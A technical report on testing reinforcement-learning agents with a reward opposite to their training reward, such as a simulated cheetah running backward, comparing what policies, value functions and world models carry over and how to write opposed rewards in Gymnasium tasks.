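# Testing reinforcement-learning agents on the opposite of their training reward

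## The test and the ideas it rests on

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a simulated cheetah learns to run forward and must then run backward without further practice. The experiment uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent gathered all its experience while earning reward for forward speed. It then ran backward about as well as an agent whose experience came from random movements.

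The primary reward is the reward an agent trains on. An opposed reward tests the agent on the opposite behaviour in the same environment, such as running backward after training to run forward. The body, ground and physics stay the same, so unfamiliar surroundings cannot explain a failure. The agent may never have learned what happens when it moves its legs in reverse, or it may have learned this in a form that is useful only for running forward.

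### Reward, policy and model

At every time step the environment has a state, which for the cheetah consists of the positions and speeds of its trunk and joints. The agent chooses an action, which is the torques to apply at the joints. The simulator then computes the next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Sekar and colleagues define the backward reward as max(0, min(v/10, 1)), where v is backward speed in metres per second. The forward reward uses the same formula with forward speed as v. A cheetah running forward at 5 metres per second receives 0.5 per step on the primary reward and 0 on the opposed one. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, so it cannot exceed 1,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

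Many methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end.

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Its value function gives the discounted return to expect from a state when the agent follows that policy:

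V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

A related function, the Q-function, takes both a state and a first action, so comparing its outputs for different actions shows which action is best.

Researchers describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, which has six parts: the states, the actions, the transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, the distribution of starting states, the reward function and the discount factor. An opposed-reward test replaces the reward function and keeps the other five the same.

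Whether what the agent has learned stays accurate after that replacement depends on whether it incorporates the reward. A value function does, so the high value it assigns to a cheetah at full forward gallop is wrong once only backward motion counts, and a policy tuned to those values is wrong too. The transition function contains no reward, so any approximation of it that the agent has learned, called a dynamics model or world model, is exactly as accurate after the switch as before.

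Model-free agents learn a policy, a value function or both directly from rewards. Model-based agents learn a dynamics model and pair it with a planner, a procedure that finds good actions for a given reward inside the model. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard planner, model predictive control, which searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over a limited number of steps. In its simplest form, the planner tries many random sequences in the model, carries out the first action of the best one, and searches again from the new state. Another kind of planner trains a whole policy on trajectories that the model generates. Dreamer, the forward-trained agent in the cheetah experiment, works this way. It blurs the division between the two types a little, because it finishes training with both a dynamics model and a policy that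 is as closely tied to forward running as any model-free agent's.

A dynamics model predicts one step at a time, so errors build up when the planner chains predictions together. For this reason, Jeen calls such models near-sighted and value functions far-sighted. A model's accuracy also depends on the experience it was trained on, and an agent rewarded for forward speed mostly experiences forward running.

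The main experiments use three methods. Plan2Explore, by Sekar and colleagues, learns a world model from camera images by steering the agent towards situations where an ensemble of predictors disagrees, then uses that model for rewards the agent is given only later. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPAX, which also explores where the model is uncertain for lack of data, and adds an optimistic planner and proofs of convergence. *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) presents COMBRL, which extends the idea to continuous time and uses a single weight to balance the task's reward against model uncertainty.

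### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

All three papers call their tests zero-shot. The phrase has two uses in this literature, and they lead to different experiments.

In one use, the experimenter runs a frozen policy. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines zero-shot policy transfer as training an agent on one set of environment instances and then running it in another, with no extra training there and no data from there beforehand. A policy with memory may still adapt within an episode. This is a poor test for the cheetah because the result is predictable. An ordinary policy takes only the state as input, so it receives no sign that the reward has changed. It produces the same torques as before, and the cheetah runs forward and earns almost no reward.

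In the other use, the experimenter keeps the learned model and computes a new policy in it. Sekar and colleagues set out the steps for Plan2Explore:

1. Give the agent the new reward function after exploration has ended.
2. Use that function to label the stored experience with rewards, and train a reward predictor on the labels.
3. Train a new policy inside the world model to maximise the predicted reward.
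4. Run the policy in the simulator and record its return.

The agent has no contact with the environment between the first step and the last. Sukhija and colleagues likewise plan for each new task with the average prediction of their learned model. In the COMBRL paper, Iten and colleagues write that they train policies on a primary task and assess zero-shot performance on another, which sounds like a frozen policy, but their description of the procedure shows that they evaluate the learned model on the new tasks. The main papers therefore all use the learned-model sense, and in this report "zero-shot" means that the agent has no further interaction with the environment once the new reward is given, though it may do any amount of computation inside the model.

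Some researchers would not call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) reserves the term for agents that perform well on any reward "with no extra training, planning, or finetuning", and counts the heavy planning that world models need against them. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also exclude planning, arguing that a planner builds behaviours that the agent's learned representation does not already encode. The strictest form of their definition, which they call instant extraction, requires that the computation needed to obtain a policy for a new reward not grow with the number of behaviours encoded. By this standard, Plan2Explore, OPAX and COMBRL do not perform zero-shot reinforcement learning.

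The dispute is largely about a word, but each definition suits a different purpose. Someone who wants a robot that reacts at once to a new command has good reason to forbid long computation. The ban on new experience is the one that matters for finding out what an agent has learned about its environment, because even hours of computation inside a model add no new observations of how the cheetah's feet push against the ground.

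### The simulators and the bodies

The experiments use two public collections of simulated tasks. OpenAI released Gym in 2016, and the Farama Foundation now maintains its successor, Gymnasium. DeepMind published the DeepMind Control Suite in 2018. Each task combines a body, its physics and a default reward behind a common interface, so different groups can compare algorithms on the same problem. An experimenter builds an opposed-reward test by replacing the default reward and keeping the rest of the task.

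Sekar and colleagues ran their opposed test on the Control Suite's cheetah alone. The other two groups used more bodies:

| Body | What it is | Suite in OPAX | Suite in COMBRL's opposed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | A rod on a hinge, with a motor too weak to lift it directly | Gym | Gym |
| MountainCar | An underpowered car in a valley | Gym | Gym |
| Reacher | A two-link arm whose tip must reach a target point | Control Suite | Gym |
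| Pusher | A robot arm that pushes an object to a marked place | not used | Gym |
| HalfCheetah (Cheetah in the Control Suite) | A two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane | Control Suite | Gym |
| Hopper | A one-legged jumper that moves in a vertical plane | not used | Gym |
| Swimmer | A chain of links that propels itself through fluid | Control Suite | not used |

The same animal is a slightly different task in two suites because the default rewards differ. Raw returns also can't be compared across bodies. The Control Suite's cheetah receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, whereas the Gym-style Pendulum reward that Iten and colleagues write out is a sum of penalties for angle, speed and effort, and never rises above zero. Inputs differ too, since Plan2Explore uses 64-by-64-pixel images, while OPAX and COMBRL use the state itself.

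The bodies also differ in how similar the opposed task is to the primary one. In the equations that Iten and colleagues give for MountainCar, full throttle adds at most 0.0015 to the car's velocity per unit of time, and the slope can take away up to 0.0025. The car therefore has to roll back up the left slope to build momentum before it can climb the hill on the right. An agent that masters the primary task has already spent time on the left slope, which it must climb in the opposed task. Pendulum is similar. At full power its motor supplies about 40 per cent of the torque needed to hold the rod level, so the rod must swing to and fro through the lower half of its circle on the way up. A cheetah, however, does not have to run backward in order to run forward, so its test should be harder than the car's or the pendulum's for an agent that explored only in pursuit of its primary reward.

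### Changing the reward and changing the environment

Most tests of generalisation in reinforcement learning change something other than the reward. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) separated within-task generalisation, where only the simulator's random seed varies, from out-of-task generalisation, where the experimenter alters the physics, the reward or the starting states. Later benchmarks concentrated on altered scenes. In Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, an agent trains on 200 generated levels and is tested on the full range. The Distracting Control Suite recolours objects and moves the camera. Robotics researchers train agents in simulation and deploy them on hardware whose physics never quite matches the simulator's.

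In a 2021 survey, Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments, of which 42 varied the state (the layout or starting position, for instance), 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Many varied several of these at once, but none varied the reward alone. They called reward variation "very under-studied".

Part of the reason is that recolouring a scene is easy. Changing the reward also raises a more basic problem. A policy that runs forward can still be the best one after the sky changes colour, but when the reward flips, the same state calls for opposite actions, so no policy that sees only the state can do well on both rewards. The experimenter has to give the agent the new reward, either by passing it to a planner or by building a policy that takes a description of the reward as an input.

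Kirk and colleagues expected planning with a world model to help especially with new rewards, provided the reward function is available to the planner. Their evidence was limited and not very encouraging. The model-based agent MuZero generalised well to new game levels but less well on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks in which the reward changes.

Their complaint about neglect is now out of date. So many methods now train agents without task rewards and give them a reward function at test time that Di Ventura and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of them in 2025. New methods, such as *TD-JEPA* (2025), continue to appear. However, most of this work gives no special attention to opposed rewards. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), the usual test reports average performance over a series of tasks. An agent could therefore have a reasonably good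 average while failing on the one task that reverses another.

The test uses opposed rewards because a reward that is merely new may still favour the old behaviour. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They trained agents on partly randomised rewards and scored them on the original one. As they point out, any policy that finds some positive reward and optimises for it will also do well on the original task, since both rewards favour keeping the episode going. A good score is therefore little evidence of what the agent can do with a new aim. The cheetah's backward reward avoids this problem because running forward earns exactly zero on it. Some opposed rewards can still partly reward the old behaviour. The backward-hopping reward that Iten and colleagues wrote for Hopper keeps the original bonus for a healthy posture, which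 a hopper can also collect while travelling forward.

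## Deciding which part of the agent is carried over

An experimenter could carry Dreamer's policy, value function or dynamics model into a test with the opposite reward. Simple algebra gives the policy's score in advance. An agent that reuses the value function can fail even if it has learned every value exactly. If the experimenter carries over the dynamics model, the result depends on what that model learned to predict.

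### The frozen policy

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2020), in *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models*, write the expected return of a policy π, averaged over the trajectories that it produces, as:

J(π, r) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A frozen policy produces the same trajectories whichever reward the experimenter uses to score them. Under exact negation every reward in the sum changes sign, and the minus sign moves outside:

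J(π, −r) = E[−r₀ − γr₁ − γ²r₂ − …] = −J(π, r)

A policy that averages 800 on the primary reward will therefore average −800 on its negation. Running it again would show only random variation between episodes. The identity also holds for undiscounted sums and for the continuous-time return used by Iten and colleagues, which integrates the reward over a fixed period.

An experimenter who would rather not report negative scores can subtract the reward from a constant c. If every episode lasts exactly T steps and there is no discounting, then:

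J(π, c − r) = cT − J(π, r)

On a Control Suite task with 1,000 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, setting c = 1 turns a score of 800 into 200. With discounting, c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) replaces cT. The conversion requires a fixed episode length, because if a fall ends the episode, T becomes the policy's average episode length, and the policy can collect extra reward by staying upright.

When episodes have a fixed length, both versions rank frozen policies in the reverse order of their training scores, so the best forward runner comes last. If the primary reward never drops below zero, a cheetah that lies still comes first, but this is little evidence that it understands running.

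A semantic opposite negates the progress term but keeps the effort penalty, so a policy's new score is no longer the negative of its old one. Suppose a policy earns 900 for forward progress and loses 100 for effort, for a total of 800. Under the opposed reward, the same policy gets −900 − 100 = −1,000. The test still adds no information, because anyone who saved the states and actions from the original evaluation can calculate this score without running the policy again. The only exception is a policy that takes the reward as an input, since its actions may change when the reward does.

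### The value function

A Q-function scores actions, and the agent pursues the primary reward by picking the action with the highest score. Picking the lowest-scoring action instead does not work for the negated reward, although it needs no model and no further training.

Researchers write Q* for the Q-function of the best possible policy. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Consider a task with at most two moves and no discounting:

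| First move | Second move | Primary reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Up | +10 | −10 |
| Left | Down | −10 | +10 |
| Right | none | +1 | −1 |

Under the primary reward, Q* is 10 for going left, because the best next move is up, and 1 for going right. An agent that picks the action with the lowest Q* therefore goes right and earns −1 under the negated reward. The best plan under the negated reward is to go left and then down, which earns +10. The value of 10 for going left is correct for the primary reward, but it depends on going up next, which an agent maximising the negated reward would not do.

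The general reason is that evaluating a fixed policy is linear in the reward, while finding the best policy is not. For any fixed π, negating the reward negates Q^π. The best policy for the new reward requires a maximum over policies:

Q* for −r = max over π of (−Q^π for r) = −(min over π of Q^π for r)

So the negated task depends on the worst return the agent could bring about after each action, while Q* for the primary reward gives only the best. Adding an action's Q* values for the two tasks gives the gap between its best and worst returns. In the example, this gap is 20 for going left and 0 for going right. Picking the action with the lowest primary Q* is safe when the gap is the same for every available action, as it always is at the last decision. An agent that starts at the choice between up and down would correctly go down. The shortcut may therefore seem sound on tasks where each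 action determines its own reward, then fail on tasks that require several steps of preparation.

The values of an agent that moves at random would work better here. For that agent, going left is worth 0, the average of +10 and −10, and going right is worth 1. Choosing the lowest-valued action now means going left, then down at the second move. This works because the random policy is fixed, so negating its values gives its exact values under the negated reward. Choosing the best action by a policy's exact values never produces a worse policy than the one evaluated, though it may not produce the best one. Successor features also rely on the fact that a fixed policy's values are linear in the reward.

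### The dynamics model

In a dynamics model of the same task, left leads to a second choice, between up and down. The model also specifies the end states that up, down and right lead to. A planner can use this model unchanged with the negated reward, working backward from the end states. Down is worth 10, so left is also worth 10, while right is worth −1. The planner therefore goes left and then down.

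*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a formal version of this argument. It uses a world model's error to bound the regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) of planning in that model. The bound holds for any reward function, including the primary reward and its opposite. However, the proof assumes that the model's internal representation is rich enough to reproduce the expected return of any policy under any reward. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on what the model learned to predict.

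The assumption is easy to accept for a model that predicts the state itself, as in OPAX and COMBRL, because the experimenter can apply the new reward formula directly to the predicted positions and speeds. Plan2Explore's model compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers, none of which individually represents a quantity such as backward speed. Sekar and colleagues therefore need a reward predictor, which is another part that can go wrong.

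*HarmonyDream* (2023) divides model-based methods by what they learn to predict. Explicit methods learn to predict both future observations and rewards, while implicit methods learn from reward prediction alone and so capture only the dynamics that matter to the task. For example, an explicit model of the cheetah has to account for a leg swinging backward because the leg is visible in the next image, whereas an implicit model has to do so only if the movement affects the reward.

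### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply the theory behind implicit models. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on whatever planning will use. Their definition relies on the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and a function v over states, and computes the expected reward for one step plus the discounted v of the next state:

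T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. The models may differ in every other way. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), such models can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the primary task, and can outperform conventional models of the same capacity on that task.

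The two-move task shows the drawback. Suppose the set contains only the best primary policy, which goes left and then up, and the model wrongly predicts +9 instead of −10 for going down but is otherwise correct. The model is value equivalent for that policy, because the policy never goes down, and a planner using the model still finds the best primary plan. After negation, the model predicts −10 for up and −9 for down, so going left looks worse than going right. The planner goes right and earns −1, the same result as picking the lowest Q*.

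Adding a policy that goes down would rule this model out. Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models, until just a perfect model is left. When the rewards are known and there are finitely many states and actions, guaranteeing this requires as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent functions as there are states.

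Equivalence for a set of functions provably extends to all linear combinations of those functions, so a model that is equivalent for an old policy's value function v is also equivalent for −v. This doesn't guarantee that a model good enough for a reward is good enough for its negation, because the opposed task calls for new policies, whose value functions need not be linear combinations of the old ones.

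Semantic opposites are harder to handle than exact negations, for which the experimenter can at least flip the sign of the model's predicted reward. The forward reward of Sekar and colleagues is zero at every backward speed, so moving backward at 1 metre per second earns the same reward as at 8. Training on that reward does not directly teach a model to represent the difference between these speeds, which the backward reward measures.

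### The evidence from MuZero

MuZero is the best-known implicit agent, and reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It converts the observation into a hidden state and updates that state for each move it considers. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, states that the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. At each simulated step, the model is trained to predict the reward, the value, and how often the agent's own search tried each move, all of which depend on the primary reward.

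In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate MuZero's learned model is for behaviour unlike the behaviour that produced its training data. They trained 20 or more agents on each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. From sampled states, they compared the true return of every sequence of four or eight actions with the model's prediction. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents adopted later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

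The second experiment by He and colleagues is closer to an opposed-reward test. MuZero normally plans with a policy prior, a learned policy that steers the search towards familiar moves. They removed the prior and replaced the learned value estimates with random playouts in the learned model, so the search had to rely on the model alone. The search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

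These runs used the reward the agents had trained on. An opposed reward ought to be harder, because the policy prior would favour the wrong moves. The experimenter would have to remove the prior, leaving only unguided search, which had already failed on the original task. He and colleagues did not reverse any reward, so this is an inference, but there is no obvious reason why reversal would help.

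It is less clear that the training targets cause the error. Any model becomes less accurate on actions that rarely appear in its data, and He and colleagues leave open how a model trained to reconstruct observations would compare. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) partly answers this question by describing a version of MuZero with an added reconstruction loss. In Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid, this loss penalised differences between predicted and true future states. The model then matched the environment more closely, although planning contributed to the agent's performance in much the same way as before. At least some of MuZero's error therefore seems to come from its targets.

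van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, did change the reward. Their version of Mountain Car has one goal on the hilltop, worth 4, and another at the bottom of the valley, worth 2. After training, the hilltop's value drops to 1. The agent first experiences the new reward only near the hilltop, in an area it cannot leave. The question is whether it then heads for the valley from everywhere else. The reward is not a negation, but the best direction reverses over most of the state space.

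An ideal model-based agent would switch to the new reward immediately and have zero regret. MuZero's best setting had a regret equivalent to 2,240 training steps of complete failure, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero's model therefore helped, but not nearly as much as a good model should on such a simple task. The agents kept training with the new reward, which makes this test easier than a zero-shot one.

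van Seijen and colleagues suspect that the old policy is built into MuZero's predictions, and they demonstrate the effect in a small gridworld. A model that predicts one step ahead had a regret of 1,680, one that predicts two steps ahead had 24,870, and one that predicts five had 34,770. The two-step model takes only the first action as input, so its forecast silently includes whatever second action the old policy used to take. When the agents learned the second task from scratch, the order was the other way round and the five-step model learned fastest. Efficiency on a single task is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the reward changes.

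*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) studies an agent derived from MuZero that explores before it is given a task. Carrying over the dynamics model and the prior policy contributed most to its success. This suggests that an agent of this family can learn a reusable model if its experience is broad enough. The result doesn't show that a model trained on forward running could support backward running, because the agent explored without a task reward and practised the new task before its final score.

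### Why predicting observations is not always enough

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) point out in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that the difference between explicit and implicit models is one of degree, so this distinction does not fully determine which models pass the test. The latent states of MuZero may depend entirely on the training reward, and those of Dreamer partly, because Dreamer learns to predict images and rewards together. Paster and colleagues similarly complain that training representations on rewards compromises their ability to generalise to new tasks. This matters for the cheetah experiment because the forward-trained Dreamer differs from Plan2Explore both in the experience it gathered and in having a reward shape its latent state during that time.

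Tamassia and colleagues trained DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, to reach the top-right room of a four-room building, then moved the goal to the diagonally opposite room. They ran this test on two sizes of a flat grid and two sizes of a 3D version, and added a box-pushing puzzle with reversed targets. They adapted DreamerV3 to the new tasks the same way as Plan2Explore. With its model frozen, DreamerV3 failed on all five tasks. When they retrained the whole model on the stored data, it succeeded only on the smallest grid.

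DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or the puzzle, so its failures there are weak evidence about transfer. The paper's own variant is a more informative comparison. It keeps most of Dreamer's design but also predicts the coordinates of the agent or the boxes, and computes the reward from these alone. When given the true coordinates during training, it adapted almost immediately on all five tasks, and without them it still adapted on four. Dreamer never had the coordinates, so the comparison was not quite even. Still, it appears that a model can predict movement adequately and fail because it has no reliable basis for computing a new reward.

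The planner can also cause failures. When Tamassia and colleagues used a tree search instead of training a new policy, the variant trained on full coordinates solved 75.6 per cent of the test episodes. The same search with a perfect simulator solved 79.3 per cent, so a flawless model would have prevented only a few of the failures.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) put two targets in opposite corners of the Reacher task and lowered the value of one, again showing the agents only the area around the changed target. Two image-predicting agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, failed to redirect the arm. DreamerV2's reward predictor was visibly wrong. When the agent kept its old experience, it continued to overestimate the target that had lost value. When the experimenters cleared that experience, the agent learned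 the new value but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

Neither fault has to arise in an opposed-reward test, because the experimenter has the new reward function and can use it to relabel all the old experience. Wan and colleagues also warn about planners that rely on an old value function and update it only in states the agent currently visits. Training a new value function on the whole stored dataset avoids that problem too.

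A reusable model does not have to reconstruct its observations either. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared DreamerV3, which does reconstruct them, with two related methods that learn to match compressed versions instead. They kept task rewards from altering any of the three models during exploration. The agents explored with a two-legged walker, then had to stand, walk and run without further practice. With camera images, reconstruction worked particularly well for curiosity-driven agents. With joint readings, one of the related methods, R2-Dreamer, could also transfer strongly. These tasks are an easier test than running backward, because they build on one another and none reverses another. Still, the results suggest that keeping the primary reward out of the model's training matters more than reconstructing every pixel.

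A low score on an opposed reward can thus have quite different causes, depending on the part that the experimenter carried over:

| Part carried over | What it is told about the new reward | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Nothing | The old behaviour earns little on the new reward, which the experimenter could have calculated beforehand |
| Q* for the primary reward, used by picking the lowest value | Only that the sign has changed | The shortcut is invalid, even if every value is exact |
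| Dynamics model that predicts states | The reward formula, which the planner applies to predicted states | The model is wrong about the states or actions that the new task needs, or the planner is too weak |
| Dynamics model that predicts observations through a latent state | The reward function, usually through a new predictor trained on relabelled experience | Either of the causes for a state-predicting model, or a poor reward predictor, or a latent state shaped too closely to the primary reward |
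| Value-equivalent model | A sign change on its predicted reward for an exact negation; otherwise a new reward predictor | Any of the causes for a latent-state model, or training that never required the model to represent what the new task needs |

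## Writing the opposed reward

An agent can also score well or badly because the opposed reward favours something other than the intended opposite. The experimenter has to turn "run backward" into a formula that gives a number for every state and action. Several formulas look like the opposite of running forward, but they reward quite different behaviour.

### Kinds of opposition

Exact negation and the complement, which subtracts the reward from a constant such as 1, both change the reward after it has been computed. If the reward is 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, the complement amounts to a logical NOT of the goal. A semantic opposite instead changes what the formula rewards. A common form is the mirrored target, which keeps the formula and changes only the favoured place or posture, for example from the hill on the right to the hill on the left.

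The cheetah shows how far apart these can be. With the clamp that Sekar and colleagues use, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, the rewards per step are:

| Motion | Primary reward | Exact negation | Complement | Clamped backward speed | Backward speed ÷ 10, no clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward at 5 m/s | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lying still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backward at 5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
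| Backward at 10 m/s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that lies still earns the maximum reward under both the exact negation and the complement. Clamping removes the differences between backward speeds, and no arithmetic on the clamped value can recover them, so Sekar and colleagues reversed the sign of the velocity before clamping it.

Their formula has its own drawback. A cheetah that runs forward scores zero rather than a negative number, the same as one that never moves, so the experimenter can't tell from a return near zero which of the two happened.

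The clamp may also make the test harder for the forward-trained Dreamer, which needs a new reward predictor. If nearly all of its stored experience is forward running, nearly all the new labels are zero, and the predictor has little to learn from. Without the clamp, the labels would be higher for slow forward running than for fast. Dreamer's early episodes probably contain some backward movement, so the labels are unlikely to be all zero. Still, the shortage of nonzero labels would handicap Dreamer in addition to any shortcomings in its dynamics model.

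Sekar and colleagues also wrote two rewards for flipping, which apply the same formula to the cheetah's angular velocity with a cap of 5 radians per second. Flipping forward is the opposite of flipping backward, but neither is the opposite of running forward, so both are new tasks for an agent trained to run.

### The seven pairs in the COMBRL experiments

Iten and colleagues wrote an opposed reward for each of seven tasks. The first three columns below are theirs, and the last follows from the physics of each environment.

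| Environment | Primary task | Opposed task | What happens if the agent applies no force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Go up the hill on the right | Go up the hill on the left | The car stays in the valley |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Run backward | The cheetah goes nowhere |
| Hopper | Hop forward | Hop backward | The hopper collects a survival bonus until it falls |
| Pendulum | Balance upright | Swing down | The rod falls at the slightest tilt, then swings past the bottom |
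| Pendulum | Keep down | Swing up | The rod hangs still |
| Reacher | Reach the target | Keep away from the target | The fingertip keeps its starting distance |
| Pusher | Push the object to the target | Push the object away | The object keeps its starting distance |

In the last two rows, an agent that does nothing can still earn reward. Gymnasium's *Reacher* starts every episode with the arm almost straight and pointing the same way, and places the target at random, so the fingertip often begins well away from the target. Gymnasium's *Pusher* resamples the object's position until it is more than 0.17 metres from the goal. The baseline for both tasks is therefore the score of a motionless arm, which may be well above zero.

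### When an effort penalty becomes a bonus

Most Gym rewards subtract a penalty for effort, and exact negation turns it into a bonus. In Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the reward is the forward velocity minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. The six torques each lie between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per step. A cheetah trained on the-negated reward can then get 0.6 per step by applying full torque at every joint, even if it doesn't move. This bonus is small compared with the reward for running backward at 5 metres per second, but it could matter a good deal when the cheetah has barely learned to move.

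MO-Gymnasium, a version of the collection, returns each part of the reward separately, so the choice of opposite is explicit in the weights. Weights of 1.0 on forward running and 0.1 on the control cost reproduce the standard reward. Negating both weights gives the exact negation, while negating only the running weight gives the semantic opposite.

Exact negation causes much more trouble in Pusher. The Gymnasium reward subtracts the distance from the object to the goal, half the distance from the fingertip to the object, and 0.1 times the sum of seven squared torques. Each torque can reach 2, so full effort subtracts 0.1 × 7 × 4 = 2.8 per step. Exact negation adds 2.8 instead, as much as another 2.8 metres between the object and the goal would add. The negated reward also increases as the fingertip moves away from the object, which the arm must touch to push. An agent could therefore score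 very well by flailing in empty space. A semantic opposite reverses only the term for the object's distance from the goal, so the reward is still higher when the fingertip is near the object and the torques are small.

Negating the MountainCar reward can produce a car that appears to be attempting the original task. In the version that Iten and colleagues write out, the car receives 100 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² for throttle u, which lies between −1 and 1. Under the exact negation, it loses 100 for reaching the goal and receives 0.1u² for using the throttle. This reward doesn't favour going left, so a car that starts near the valley floor can earn the maximum by holding the throttle fully open to the right. Without a run-up from the left, it never reaches the goal, and it collects the largest possible throttle bonus throughout.

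Gymnasium's current versions make the semantic opposite easy to write. HalfCheetah and Hopper accept a weight for the forward term, and Reacher and Pusher accept one for the distance term. According to the documented formulas, setting that weight to −1 reverses the aim and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

### The pendulum

The reward in Gymnasium's *Pendulum* is:

r = −(θ² + 0.1 × speed² + 0.001 × torque²)

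Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, between −π and π. The speed cannot exceed 8 radians per second, and the torque cannot exceed 2.

The exact negation rewards speed as well as staying down, so hanging still earns less than 2 per cent more than spinning fast. A rod that hangs still earns π², or about 9.87, per step. If the rod spins constantly at 8 radians per second and visits every angle equally often, the average of θ² is π²/3, or about 3.29, and the speed term adds 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, for a total of about 9.69 per step.

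This calculation overstates the spinning rod's reward, because gravity slows the rod on the way up. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, publishes code for the same pendulum that sets the angular acceleration to (3g/2l) sin θ + 3 × torque/(ml²), with no friction. With Gymnasium's default gravity of 10 and a rod of unit mass and length, this becomes 15 sin θ + 3 × torque. A rod that passes the bottom at 8 radians per second and coasts reaches the top at only 2 radians per second, since 8² − 4 × 15 = 2². If the motor pushes at full torque in the direction of the spin, the speed never drops much below 6, and the average reward is roughly 8.5 per step.

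Even so, the spinning rod gets about 86 per cent of the reward for hanging still, or about 1,700 against 1,974 over a 200-step episode. An experimenter who saw only the return might conclude that the agent had nearly mastered keeping the rod down, when it was actually spinning the rod as fast as it could. The negated reward also increases with wasted torque, but by at most 0.004 per step.

The experimenter can solve this problem with a mirrored target, which keeps the original formula, including its penalties, but measures the angle from the hanging position instead of from upright. Hanging still then earns 0 per step and the idealised spin earns −9.69, so the gap between them grows from 0.18 to 9.69. After subtracting π from θ, the code must wrap the result into the range from −π to π. Otherwise, a rod hanging at θ = −π is scored as a full turn from the bottom and loses about 39.5 per step,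 even though the same position written as θ = π loses nothing.

### Episodes that can end early

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the last. The episode ends after 500 steps, or sooner if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Exact negation changes the reward for each step to −1. An agent that balances the pole to the end then gets −500, and one that drops it after ten steps gets −10, so the best policy is to drop the pole at once. This is in a sense the opposite task, but it requires very little knowledge of how carts and poles move.

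CartPole's primary reward is always 1 per step, so its complement, 1 minus the reward, is zero for every possible behaviour. Subtracting the reward from 2 instead gives 1 per step, which is the original task. Because CartPole's episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the negated reward can change it from rewarding dropping the pole to rewarding balancing it.

Gymnasium also offers an older CartPole reward, which is 0 on every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, when it is −1. Negating it gives a reward of 1 for failing, and without discounting, the return is the same however long the agent takes to fail. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is roughly 0.9 for failing after about ten steps and 0.37 for failing after a hundred, so the agent again does better by failing sooner.

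Gymnasium's *Hopper* gives a bonus of 1 for each step in a healthy posture, plus the forward velocity, minus a small effort penalty. The episode ends if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or leans more than 0.2 radians. Exact negation turns the bonus into a penalty of 1 per step. Leaving effort aside, hopping backward then gives a positive reward only above 1 metre per second, and a hopper that travels backward at half that speed for 1,000 steps gets −500. One that falls over after 20 steps gets only about −20.

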